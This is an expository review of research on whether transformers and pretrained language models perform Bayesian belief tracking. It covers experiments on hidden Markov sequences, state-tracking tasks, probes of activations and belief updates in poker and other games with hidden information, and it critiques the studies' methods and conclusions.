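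The transformer had nine layers and 2.68 million weights. It trained on 6.4 million sequences of 20 signals each. Agarwal and colleagues measured its errors by averaging the difference between the entropy of its forecast and that of the exact forecast. Entropy expresses the uncertainty of a forecast in bits. It is zero when one outcome is certain and 2.32 bits when five outcomes are equally likely. They also trained a variant without attention in the top two layers.

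| Length of sequence | Error of the full network | Error without attention in the top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 signals (as in training) | 0.000075 bits | 0.0016 bits |
| 30 signals | 0.0125 bits | 0.555 bits |
| 50 signals | 0.0288 bits | 1.79 bits |

Five networks with different random initial weights gave nearly the same results. Renaming the hidden states made no difference either, so the network had not learned a meaning for particular labels.

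Agarwal and colleagues call this exact Bayesian inference. At 20 signals the agreement is very close, but entropy is an incomplete test because a forecast of 70% "a" and 30% "b" has the same entropy as the reverse. They acknowledge this and report two measures that compare the full distributions. The total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one forecast into the other, averaged 0.018. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged 0.00011 nats. If both averages cover the same predictions, one must be wrong, because with a divergence that small the average distance can be at most about 0.007. A distance of 0.018 would still be good enough for most decisions, but the inference would not be exact.

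The paper is also inconsistent about what the network learned to predict. In one place the target is the current hidden state, and in another it is the next signal. The difference matters because learning is much easier for a network that receives hidden states as labels.

The average error grew almost 400-fold from 20 to 50 signals, which raises a further doubt. It was still small at 50 signals, about the difference in entropy between forecasts of 60% and 64%. Agarwal and colleagues note that the error rose smoothly, with no jump after the twentieth signal, and conclude that the network had learned a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. They attribute the growth to accumulated numerical drift.

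However, drift should not keep growing in a true recursive update on processes like these. Randomly drawn hidden Markov models usually mix fast, so old errors fade and the total error levels off. The rise looks more like the result of a computation that fits the trained positions and works less well beyond them. The difference can be large. The variant in the table had an error of under two thousandths of a bit at 20 signals, but its forecasts were useless at 50.

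Fast mixing also makes the task easier than it sounds. If only the last few signals matter, a network can do well on a long sequence without keeping track of earlier ones.

### Three abilities and four kinds of network

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the transformer with an LSTM, Mamba and an MLP. The LSTM and the newer Mamba are recurrent, meaning that they read one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. In Mamba, each token controls how the memory changes. The MLP has neither attention nor memory and receives all the tokens so far as one long input.

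The three tasks test different abilities. The accumulation task tests whether the network can gather evidence about a fixed hidden state. The network sees examples from a hidden one-to-one matching of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, then has to predict the output for a new input. The correct prediction assigns equal probability to every output that has not appeared yet. The hidden Markov models test transport, the ability to carry a belief forward while the state changes. In the binding task, the network reads 16 pairs of symbols and then has to recall the partner of a given symbol.

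| Network | Accumulation (error in bits) | Transport (error in bits) | Binding (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

From these results, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that transformers have all three abilities, Mamba has the first two, and LSTMs have only accumulation. But the ranking on transport depends heavily on tuning. The transformer in this comparison is almost the same size as the network in the earlier table but has about 650 times its error, and Mamba's error falls between the two.

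The format of the task may also explain the LSTM's failure on transport better than a difficulty with beliefs does. To update a belief, the network has to find the right probabilities in the opening tokens and multiply by them, which takes some of the same retrieval as binding. When the process never changes, a network can store the probabilities in its weights. Hu and colleagues found that a one-layer simple recurrent network learned every process they tried under that condition.

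### Processes that transformers fail to learn

For each experiment, Hu and colleagues generated five million sequences of 120 signals from one fixed process. They trained the recurrent network and transformers with one to seven layers. In some experiments the training data included the exact belief after every signal, while in others the networks learned only from the next signal. They counted a network as successful up to a given length if its error, usually measured as total variation distance, stayed below 0.05. The recurrent network succeeded at the full length on every task, learned faster than the transformers, and was at least as accurate.

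The transformers did well on randomly drawn processes, even with few layers, because these processes mix fast. This agrees with the results of Agarwal and colleagues, which have the same explanation.

Processes in the second group never forget, or forget very slowly. In one, each signal moves the state one step around a cycle specific to that signal, so missing a single signal can make the final answer wrong. With exact beliefs as labels, the transformers could learn these processes, but each extra layer only roughly doubled the sequence length they could handle. The paper's theorem on logarithmic depth describes networks that scale the same way.

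Every transformer failed on the process mentioned earlier that rarely reveals its hidden state, even on short sequences. This process uses the same kind of cycles, but the network never receives the beliefs, so it can learn to track the state only from the rare moments when the state is revealed.

The multiplication experiments had a similar outcome. Bai and colleagues' transformer failed when it had only the answers to learn from, and succeeded when training also included the running totals. In both cases the architecture could do the task, but the model needed help with the intermediate results to learn it. This gives some support to the sceptics' second premise, that the cause of the failures is not specific to digits. But the cause is too little feedback during training, and many processes with hidden states do not have that problem.

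Hu and colleagues also tried feeding a transformer's output back in as input every 8 or 12 tokens. Training took longer, but networks with three and four layers could then handle 60 signals on two of the slow-mixing tasks, which they could not do without this feedback. The method cannot help with the hardest process, because training provides no intermediate beliefs to feed back.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues had already reported the same weakness in tasks without randomness. They trained transformers to simulate 19 machines that follow fixed rules, including one that tracks rearrangements of five objects. When the training data gave the correct state at every step, the best of 20 networks for each task got more than 99% of states right on sequences of 100 inputs. But when the data for the five-object task gave only some of the states, transformers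 often failed to learn it, while LSTMs remained accurate.

The transformers also did worse on sequences longer than those in training, and results on the light-switch problem suggest why. Liu and colleagues trained a network on sequences in which about half of the inputs flipped the switch. Its accuracy fell when they changed that proportion and was lowest for numbers of flips that had rarely occurred in training. The network had apparently learned to count the flips and recall whether that count was even, instead of keeping track of the switch. An LSTM made no errors in the same tests.

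In these experiments the network learned from labelled states, whereas language models learn from text. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) wrote the five-object task as Python sessions so that a model could learn it from text. The commands rearrange the values of five variables, and an occasional print command shows part of the result. They first trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small language model already trained on text, on sessions of 64 commands. When the commands were simple swaps, the model could learn to track the values if a print followed every command, but its accuracy fell quickly as prints became rarer. It did not learn the task when each command could rearrange all five values.

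When smaller networks were trained from scratch on the harder version, a transformer with 280 million weights failed, but DeltaNet, a recurrent network of the same size, succeeded with all five random starts. It also handled longer sessions than it had seen in training. The only variant of DeltaNet that succeeded was one whose memory update can reverse the sign of stored values, which makes swaps possible.

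Those sessions contained no uncertainty, so they did not test beliefs. Siems and colleagues argue that DeltaNet's kind of memory has a weakness in tracking beliefs. Suppose two states are equally likely, and at each step half of the probability moves to a third state, which the next observation rules out. Bayes' rule then scales the remaining probabilities back up to one half each. DeltaNet can only multiply its memory and add to it, and cannot divide by the total, so the stored values shrink from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, until the computer rounds them to zero.

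This is a mathematical argument about natural ways to store a belief, and Siems and colleagues did not test it on trained networks. Mamba updates its memory in a similar way and did well on Agarwal and colleagues' hidden Markov models, but those sequences were short. Overall, the experiments suggest that recurrent networks do better when a state persists for a long time and feedback is rare, but they do not show that transformers are worse at handling uncertainty itself.

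### A belief with five values, stored as three

A network can also store a belief differently from what its output suggests. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 tiny transformers, with about 4,000 weights each, on groups of three tokens. One token represents a cause, either positive or negative. The other two are clues, each matching the cause with a fixed probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the set of symbols. The tokens come in random order, so the network often has to infer the cause from one or two clues.

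If a clue is right 80% of the time, one positive clue makes a positive cause 80% likely. Two positive clues raise this to 94%, and two that disagree bring it back to 50%. One negative clue gives 20% and two give 6%, so the belief can take five values.

After attention, however, the part of the activations that represents the belief takes only three values: positive, negative and neutral. Attention averages the clues instead of adding them, so two positive clues give the same value as one. The network recovers the strength of the belief near the end, when it divides the activations by their overall size. When two clues have appeared, the activations that identify them partly cancel out, which makes the overall size smaller and the belief stronger after the division.

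This produces accurate predictions on the kinds of sequences in the training data. The coarse belief in the middle of the network is therefore not a failure, but a researcher who looked only there would underestimate the network. For one set of symbols, Mohammadpour and Franke trained the networks without cases in which the cause follows both clues. The networks still did far better than chance on these cases, but their beliefs after two matching clues were too weak. The trick also only has to handle two clues, and the experiment doesn't show that it would work for twenty.

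Mohammadpour and Franke then tested whether the network uses the belief, a question Shai and colleagues had left open. According to *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, if a researcher sets the activations to represent certainty about the current state, the network's forecast should follow Bayes' rule and match that state's signal probabilities. In the two-state process, setting the belief to state 1 should produce a forecast probability of 0.8 for "a".

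Mohammadpour and Franke made a similar change by pushing the activations after attention towards a positive or negative cause. The networks' predictions of the cause and the missing clue both shifted in the proportion that Bayes' rule requires. Mohammadpour and Franke describe the mechanism as genuine Bayesian inference for this task, and the intervention is good evidence for that, at least with one or two clues.

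### The limits of training on the task itself

The researchers trained and tested each of these networks on the same kind of sequence. Even Qwen3, which had first learned from text, was trained further on the Python sessions. The results therefore show what transformers can learn about hidden states when the training data consist of little else.

The processes were also small. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states. They point out that in board games or natural language, a full belief would need more dimensions than the network has activations at a position. For example, a belief over the 1,225 pairs of cards that a poker opponent might hold needs 1,224 numbers, but Agarwal and colleagues' transformer had 256 activations per position. A larger network could represent more, but for many real problems it would have to compress the belief, and these experiments do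 not show what information it would lose.

Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what transformers can do, and leave open whether large models trained on text develop similar structures. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks for the same geometry in such models. Ordinary text rarely includes the probabilities of the process that generated it, and may reveal the hidden state late or never. In Hu, Liu and Siems's experiments, transformers did worst with this kind of rare feedback.

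## Pretrained language models predicting hidden Markov sequences

A researcher can paste a sequence such as "A C C B A" from a hidden Markov model into the prompt of an ordinary language model and read off the probabilities it gives for the next letter. The language model gets no training on the process and no description of it, so it has to infer the rules and the current hidden state from the letters. It makes each prediction in a single forward pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

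### Near the optimum on predictable processes

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested how well Qwen and Llama models predict sequences generated by hidden Markov processes in 234 settings. The processes had 2 to 64 hidden states and 2 to 64 symbols, with second eigenvalues from 0.5 (fast mixing) to 0.99 (slow mixing). For each setting, they generated 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols and checked the predictions at context lengths that doubled from 4 to 2,048 symbols.

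The researchers used the Viterbi algorithm as their benchmark. It uses the true probabilities of the process to find the single most likely sequence of hidden states, then predicts the next symbol from the last state in that sequence. The researchers counted a language model as having converged once its accuracy, the share of symbols it predicted correctly, was within 2.5 percentage points of Viterbi's accuracy and at least 95% of it.

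The language models converged reliably when the process was not very random and mixed fast. Their accuracy almost always rose with sequence length and then levelled off. Among equally random processes, slow mixing delayed convergence considerably. The number of hidden states hardly affected the speed of convergence when the researchers held the entropy constant as a share of its maximum. The choice of letters, digits or punctuation marks as symbols also made little difference, though the smallest models did somewhat worse.

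On a process with eight states and eight symbols, Qwen2.5-7B also beat the methods that had to learn from the same sequence:

- An n-gram predictor counts which symbol has followed each short run of symbols. The best version looked only at the latest symbol, because longer runs recur too rarely to give good counts.
- The Baum–Welch algorithm starts from guessed probabilities, works out how likely each hidden state was at each step, re-estimates the probabilities from the result, and repeats. A bad first guess can leave it stuck with a poor solution.
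- A spectral method counts pairs and triples of symbols and derives from them a matrix for each symbol, which it then uses to update a belief. It was unstable on short sequences and needed around 512 symbols here.

Viterbi's predictions are not quite optimal, because it treats its most likely state as certain. After the signals a, a, b in the two-state process of the first section, the most likely path stays in state 1. Viterbi therefore gives "a" a probability of 0.74 as the next signal, while the exact belief gives 0.53. Both methods would guess "a", so comparing their accuracy would not reveal the difference. Dai and colleagues compared whole distributions as well as accuracy, and in their examples the language models' forecasts also moved towards the correct probabilities.

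These results are hard to reconcile with the inference from arithmetic to beliefs. Gambardella and colleagues found that older open models multiplied badly when they had to answer at once. The two tests used different models, but they suggest that a model can multiply poorly in a single forward pass and still predict a process with hidden states well.

### Where the remaining gap comes from

A low score on a very random process may not measure the model's ability. With 16 symbols and nearly maximal entropy, even Viterbi was barely more accurate than guessing, which gets 6.25% right. Viterbi also needs longer sequences when the process mixes slowly. With eight states and a second eigenvalue of 0.99, it reached its best accuracy only after 512 symbols.

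The language models still fell short of Viterbi in some of these cases. With 16 states and a second eigenvalue of 0.95, the gap remained after 2,048 symbols. Part of such a gap arises because Viterbi starts with the true probabilities, while the language model has to learn them. A two-state process that switches once every 200 steps on average will switch only about ten times in 2,048 symbols, which is too few for any method to estimate the switching probability well.

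Dai and colleagues prove that, for the spectral method, the sequence length that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the second eigenvalue. It is therefore fifty times as long for an eigenvalue of 0.99 as for 0.5, if nothing else about the process changes. They conjecture that language models learn in a similar way, because the models' results followed the same trends.

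In July 2026, Dai, Gao and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They tested 12 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The tests covered 75 settings, mostly with four hidden states, and sequences of up to 4,096 symbols. This time the benchmark was the exact Bayes-optimal predictor. They used only the probabilities each model gave to the process's symbols, rescaled to add up to 1.

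The models' predictions again approached the optimum as the sequences grew longer. For Qwen3-8B, one of the best models, the remaining gap had no clear relationship with entropy. This seems to conflict with the 2025 finding, but in the new design the processes whose states changed most unpredictably also mixed fastest, so a harmful effect of randomness and a helpful effect of fast mixing could have cancelled out.

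The new study also weakens the claim that language models outperform Baum–Welch. With ten random starting points, the algorithm was accurate even on very short sequences, where the language models were not. However, it had the advantage of being given the number of states and the fact that the sequence came from a hidden Markov model, whereas a language model also has to discover the kind of pattern.

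Some failures came from the models rather than from the difficulty of the process. When neither the state nor the symbol changed, the sequence was a single letter repeated, yet most models failed to keep predicting it. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training on natural language. The OLMo models became markedly worse on sequences of 1,024 symbols or more, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy dropped sharply at 4,096. More observations never make an optimal predictor worse on average, so the process itself can't explain these declines.

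### When a few recent symbols are enough

If older symbols have little effect on the correct prediction, a predictor that uses only the last few symbols can do almost as well as one that uses them all. Good predictions therefore do not show that a model tracks a belief about the hidden state through the whole sequence. Suppose the two-state process emits b six times and then a, a, b, a. The table gives the probability that the next symbol is "a", as computed by predictors that use the process's true probabilities but different amounts of the sequence.

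| Signals used | Probability of "a" next |
|---|---|
| Last four | 0.66 |
| Last six | 0.61 |
| Last eight | 0.601 |
| All ten | 0.600 |

The run of b's makes this a hard case for a short window, because the signals it ignores are all evidence for the same hidden state. A window of six signals still comes within about 0.01 of the exact answer.

Suppose that the first signal reveals a hidden state that never changes, the next fifty signals are coin flips, and the 52nd repeats the first. A predictor that uses only the last fifty signals gives each possible value of the 52nd a probability of one half, while an observer who remembers the first signal can predict it with certainty. Better arithmetic would not improve the short-window predictor's forecast, because the first signal is outside its window.

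Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a small transformer uses a window of recent symbols. They trained networks on sequences from one process with three states and three symbols. A single layer with one attention head was enough, and adding up to 24 layers brought no improvement in a similar process with more symbols. The network attended mostly to about the last six symbols. Its output weights were almost the same as the best weights the researchers calculated for a predictor that uses the last eight symbols.

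In this network, attention first collects the recent symbols side by side. The rest of the layer then combines them, which matters because each symbol's meaning depends on the others. The predictions almost perfectly matched those of a table with a separate entry for every possible combination of recent symbols.

The window grew when the signals were noisier, as expected, since each signal then carries less information. It also grew when the state changed more unpredictably, which the researchers attribute to slower mixing. But by their definitions those processes mixed faster, so the rate at which older signals become less informative does not explain this result.

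### Which information drives a prediction

A pretrained model has a harder task than the small transformer because it also has to learn the rules from the prompt. Dai and colleagues considered three kinds of method it might use. A linear n-gram predictor makes its forecast by adding up a separate contribution from each recent symbol. A non-linear n-gram predictor learns a forecast for each combination of recent symbols. With four symbols and a window of six, it has 4,096 combinations to learn, while the linear predictor needs only 24 sets of weights. The spectral method updates a belief after each symbol instead of using a fixed window.

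The linear and non-linear predictors learn from the whole sequence but make each forecast from a window of recent symbols. Symbols older than the window therefore still help them learn the rules, though they don't directly affect the next prediction.

None of the three kinds matched the language models for every process and length. The researchers also proved that transformers can in principle carry out all three, so they had to look inside a model to find out which it uses. They examined Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, each with 2,048 activations per position.

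Their method, the Principal Activations Probe, first finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most across sequences. It keeps only a few of these directions, often eight, and fits a linear probe to predict a quantity, such as the exact belief, from them. This restriction makes the probe less likely to pick up faint information that the model never uses.

The researchers then chose pairs of sequences that implied different most likely states or symbols. While the model processed one sequence, they changed its activations at the last position to fit the other. In the strictest version, they made the smallest change within the eight directions that would make the probe's output match the other sequence. If the model's top prediction then becomes the one implied by the other sequence, the change altered information that the model uses.

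They compared two kinds of process in detail. In one, the state changed slowly and the signals were noisy, so a good prediction required several observations. In the other, the state changed quickly and each signal nearly identified it.

| | Slow changes, noisy signals | Fast changes, clear signals |
|---|---|---|
| Second eigenvalue | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Effect of inserting the exact belief | Changes the prediction, except in early layers | Changes the prediction |
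| Effect of inserting a forecast based on the latest symbol only | Almost none | Nearly as strong as the exact belief |
| Effect of inserting a linear forecast based on four symbols | Clearly stronger than the latest-symbol or spectral version | Strong, as are the other two |

The probe could read the latest-symbol forecast from the activations in both cases, but the model relied on that forecast only where it was good enough. Activations can therefore contain information that the model doesn't use for its prediction. OLMo-2-1B was a more extreme example. A probe could read the exact belief from its activations very well, but its predictions were poor, and even replacing all the activations at the last position did not steer them.

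In the slow process, the exact belief was already readable in Qwen's first three layers, but changing it there had no effect, probably because later layers collect information again from earlier positions, which the researchers had left unchanged. In a further test, they left the last position alone and replaced the activations at the four to six positions before it. In later layers, this often transferred the other sequence's prediction, especially with noisy signals. Replacing only one earlier position did very little.

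Dai and colleagues conclude that pretrained models learn something close to a finite-window predictor instead of carrying out optimal step-by-step inference, even where a longer memory would give better forecasts. The models' behaviour in the slow process supports this. Their forecasts came to resemble the linear predictor's after only 64 symbols, whereas those of the other two methods had not reached that point by 4,096.

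But the evidence is weaker than for the small transformer. Inserting the exact belief also changed the pretrained model's predictions, and on many of these processes a good window predictor gives nearly the same forecasts as the exact belief. The test on earlier positions is similarly ambiguous, because the activations at each of those positions could summarise everything before it.

### Longer sequences and lasting evidence

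*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* reports more favourable results on what the activations contain. The researchers gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, 20,000-symbol sequences from 40 low-entropy processes. They designed 30 of the processes themselves, so those were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

The models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. By then, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a method that knows the true probabilities but uses only the last three to five symbols, though on one process the number was 11 symbols. The model may still use more symbols than that, because a model that uses the whole record but has slightly wrong probabilities could score the same.

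Probes recovered the full beliefs from the activations with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Some of this fit arises because probes can easily read recent symbols from the activations. When the researchers used sequences in which each symbol depended on at most the previous one, probes could still recover much of the belief that the recent symbols would have implied. For most processes, though, the fit was better on the hidden Markov sequences, so the activations contained information beyond the recent symbols.

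For most combinations of model and process, a readout trained on the model's intermediate activations predicted the next symbol better than the model's own output did. Sun and colleagues found something similar with their probes in arithmetic.

The researchers also changed the belief at the last ten positions. Doing this in the final third of the layers moved the forecast towards the one implied by the new belief, while inserting an unrelated belief did not. This effect could come entirely from the part of the belief that directly determines the next-symbol forecast. The experiments don't show whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions, as it must if the model is really tracking the state.

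The two 2026 studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A belief computed from a window of recent observations can be close to the belief computed from the full sequence, so a probe could find the right geometry in a model that ignores older evidence. To distinguish such a model from one that uses the full sequence, researchers would need a process in which an early observation stays important.

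In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) studied forgetting more directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B a series of 100 die rolls or random numbers. Halfway through, the die began to favour a different face, or the average of the numbers moved from 2 to −2. The models' forecasts fitted a version of Bayes' rule that weakens the old belief before each update by raising its probabilities to a power γ below 1 and rescaling them.

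If γ were 0.9, for example, a roll from ten steps ago would count about 35% as much as a new one. All past rolls together could never count more than ten new ones, however long the record. This limit makes sense when the die may change, but with a fixed die it would prevent the observer from ever becoming confident.

Zhang and colleagues found that the fitted γ was below 1 for every model, and lower in the versions trained to follow instructions. But every series contained a sudden change, and they fitted a single γ to both halves. An ideal observer who expected such changes would also discount old rolls. The results therefore show that the models adapt, but not that they forget evidence about something that stays the same.

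A single stream of symbols is also a poor test of beliefs about a fixed state. If the state never changes, a model can learn only how often each symbol occurs, and it can predict well by counting. In poker, the hidden cards change with every hand, but the rules connecting them to a player's actions stay the same. A comparable test would contain many short episodes, each with its own fixed state.

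The 2025 study by Dai and colleagues also included data from mice, whose behaviour may depend on hidden strategies. The mice saw an image on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to choose a side. After more than 1,000 trials, the language model predicted 86.2% of their choices, compared with 82.2% for a model that neuroscientists had built around hidden states. An older standard model reached about 79%, so the visible image accounts for most of this accuracy.

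The rats had a harder task, with no image and with reward probabilities that drifted over time. The language model's predictions of their choices improved only slightly with more trials and were much worse than a specialised model's. The rats had to learn from past rewards, so predicting their choices also depends more on the history.

The two 2026 studies test models far smaller than the leading chatbots on sequences of meaningless symbols. Dai and colleagues leave testing on ordinary language with hidden structure to future work.

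## Beliefs of language models in games with hidden information

In a game with hidden information, a player has to infer a hidden fact from what others do and then choose a move, whereas a model that predicts a string of letters never has to act on its prediction. The game's result is a poor guide to whether the player inferred correctly, because it also depends on luck and the choice of move. Several groups of researchers have therefore measured what models believe during play separately from whether they win.

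### Updating a belief after a bet

Suppose an opponent might hold any of 1,225 pairs of cards, of which 245 are strong and 980 are weak. The opponent bets with 90% of their strong hands and 30% of their weak ones, and has just bet. A player who only counts cards puts the chance of a strong hand at 0.20, both before and after the bet. Updating on the bet with Bayes' rule gives weights of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for strong hands and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for weak ones, so the chance of a strong hand rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43.

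| How the player reasons | Belief in a strong hand |
|---|---|
| Uses the counts and the bet correctly | 0.43 |
| Uses both, but gets the division slightly wrong | 0.48, for example |
| Uses both, but thinks this opponent bets only 10% of weak hands | 0.69 |
| Ignores the bet | 0.20 |
| Ignores how many pairs are strong | 0.75 |

The errors in the table come from slips in calculation, wrong models of how the opponent acts, or failures to use some of the information. A single answer rarely shows the cause. For example, a player who says 0.7 may have misjudged the opponent or forgotten that strong hands are rare.

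Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, compared 1,084 beliefs that Llama 3.1 70B stated in two-player poker with two references, one that only counts the possible cards and one that also applies Bayes' rule to the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the first reference, but only by 0.014 on a distance measure that runs from 0 to about 1. The model gave the weakest hands, which the researchers call "trash", a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%.

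Ilanyan and Jain attribute this to neglect of base rates, the error in the last row of the table. A wrong model of the opponent could have the same effect, but to get from 66% to 17%, a player would have to underestimate how often trash hands lead to the observed actions, relative to other hands, by a factor of about nine. Beliefs stated before the opponent has acted would distinguish the two explanations, because at that point only the counts matter.

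The model changed its beliefs after the opponent's actions, but the changes had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06) and were three to six times too large. In the example, a bet should triple the odds on a strong hand, but it should leave them unchanged if the opponent bets with every hand. A player whose belief changes equally in both cases is ignoring this difference. Ordinary arithmetic errors would scatter the changes around the right size, so the correlation would be much higher. It is more likely that the model fails to use the evidence or assumes a strategy for the opponent that has little relation to their actual play.

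Newer models may share part of this problem. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), which compares language models with a strong poker program, concludes that the models do not seem to consider the range of cards each player could hold. It also reports that GPT-5.3 made suit errors at a rate of 2%, which are mistakes about the state of the game rather than about probabilities.

### Stated and internal beliefs

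A model may represent more about a hidden fact than appears in its output. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B for this gap in three kinds of game.

In the repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt gives the points for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from past rounds. The second game is a larger version of Kuhn poker. Each of three players gets one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20, and the highest card wins after up to three rounds of betting. In The Chameleon, three of four players know which of 16 words is the secret one. Each player in turn says one related word, and then the players vote on who doesn't know the secret.

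The researchers measured stated beliefs by adding a question about the hidden fact to the game record and asking for an immediate answer. For an opponent's card, they used the probabilities the model assigned to the numbers 1 to 20. For an opponent's strategy, the model wrote out a probability for each action.

To measure internal beliefs, the researchers trained linear probes on activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. They trained each probe on games labeled with the true answer, then tested it on new games. They used 65% of the 4,000 matrix games and 2,000 poker games for training.

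The internal beliefs were more accurate for four of the five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card, the identity of the chameleon, and the Nash equilibrium of a matrix game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is hidden only in the sense that the model has to work it out from the payoffs. Some stated beliefs were hardly better than always giving the most common answer.

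The secret word was the exception, because the stated belief was more accurate there. Unlike cards, words have no natural order, so the researchers could not use their usual probe without making it much more complex. Instead, they measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each candidate word. This method is cruder and involves no training on correct answers, which probably explains the reversal.

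The other four comparisons favour the probe in a different way, because it was trained on thousands of solved games and the model was not. Suppose an opponent plays A in all of the first three rounds. The researchers drew the probability of A uniformly from 0 to 1, so the best estimate is (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 0.8. A probe can learn this from its training games. The prompt does not mention how the researchers chose the strategies, so a model might reasonably answer 1.0. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the probe learned about the experiment.

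Sobotka and colleagues could not read the activations of closed models, but they tested the beliefs these models stated. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without writing out its reasoning, did about as well as the best open model or slightly better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, were much more accurate in almost every case.

### How much the probe infers by itself

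Like Sun and colleagues' probes for sums, these probes might do some of the inference themselves. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained another linear predictor directly on information in the prompt, such as past moves and payoffs, and compared it with the probe on Llama's activations.

This predictor was nearly as accurate as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy. Counting how often the opponent played A is enough to estimate it, and a probe that finds the past moves in the activations could do that counting itself. The probe's accuracy on strategy is therefore weak evidence that the model inferred the strategy.

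However, the predictor did no better than chance on the Nash equilibrium or the opponent's type, which is one of two strategies described in the prompt, while the probe did well above chance on both. A linear formula can't compute either from the raw information, so the network must do at least part of the computation. A stricter control would train probes on the activations of an untrained network, which also combine the inputs in non-linear ways.

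The researchers also used a measure that penalises probes for needing many examples. By this measure, the activations of Llama and Qwen made the opponent's type clearly easier to predict, and those of gpt-oss made it slightly easier. But both controls covered only the matrix games, so in poker a probe could still have learned for itself that large bets tend to come with high cards.

### Longer inferences and longer games

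In one version of the matrix game, the prompt might state that the opponent plays A with probability 0.28 if they are type one and 0.63 if they are type two. After five A's and three B's, the odds that the opponent is type two are (0.63 ÷ 0.28)⁵ × (0.37 ÷ 0.72)³, or about 7.8 to 1. The probes for the larger models identified the type in more than 75% of such games. Even an ideal observer would misidentify some, because the two strategies can be similar.

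A harder version has red and blue rounds, and each type has a separate strategy for each colour. In one example, playing A in a red round favours type one by 16 to 1, while playing A in a blue round slightly favours type two. Linear probe accuracy fell below 65%. In a third version, the prompt gives only each type's payoffs, so the model must first work out how each type would play. Accuracy stayed about as low or fell further, in some cases nearly to chance. The model's stated beliefs and the readings of a more powerful non-linear probe also became less accurate, so the decline is not just a limit of linear probes.

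In the first two versions, the prompt states exactly how each type plays, so wrong assumptions about the opponent cannot explain the open models' errors. The coloured rounds also contained at least as much evidence as the simple version. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the coloured rounds when they could reason in writing, probably because two pairs of strategies are more likely to differ clearly than one pair. The open models seem to have failed to combine information they had been given.

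Long games caused another problem, which Sobotka and colleagues measured with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. The coefficient comes from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, in which Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues found that it rises with model size. It is the correlation between the actual changes in a belief's log-odds and the changes that Bayes' rule requires. In the simple version above, every A should add log(0.63 ÷ 0.28), or 0.81, to the log-odds on type two, whether it comes in round 2 or round 20.

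The models' internal beliefs started close to this standard, but their coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama's updates in the matrix games were about the right size at first but later too small. The models' stated beliefs were less coherent than their internal beliefs at the start, and also became less coherent during play. The coherence of GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated beliefs declined more slowly.

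A network that tracks the share of A's instead of their number would behave like this, because one more action can change the share by up to a half in round 2 but by at most a twentieth in round 20. Mohammadpour and Franke's small transformers averaged clues in a similar way. If this possible explanation is right, the models lose track of how much evidence they have rather than multiply badly.

The decline in poker is harder to interpret. To calculate the correct updates, the researchers queried the opponent's model for the probability of each bet with each card. A player who expected the opponent to bet differently would score badly even if they applied Bayes' rule correctly.

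Sobotka and colleagues also found that the opponent's first and latest actions were the easiest to read from Llama's activations in round 15. A probe learned to recover these after about 20 passes through its training data, but needed more for the rounds in between. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, every round should count equally. This suggests that the model may give too much weight to the first and latest rounds, but how easily a probe can read an action does not measure its effect on the model's belief.

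### From belief to move

Once a player has a belief, choosing between A and B takes a short calculation. Sobotka and colleagues calculated which action had the higher expected payoff under each model's internal belief. In about 95% of matrix games, that action would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama, the calculated choices achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy, while Llama's own play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play.

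These figures do not show that Llama ignored its beliefs, because the best action often doesn't depend on what the opponent will do. In the paper's example prompt, B earns 9.6 points against 4.2 for A if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 against 4.4 if the opponent plays B. The researchers drew payoffs at random, so one action should be better whatever the opponent does in about half of all games. A model that plays badly in nearly all of them must also have trouble comparing payoffs or acting on the comparison.

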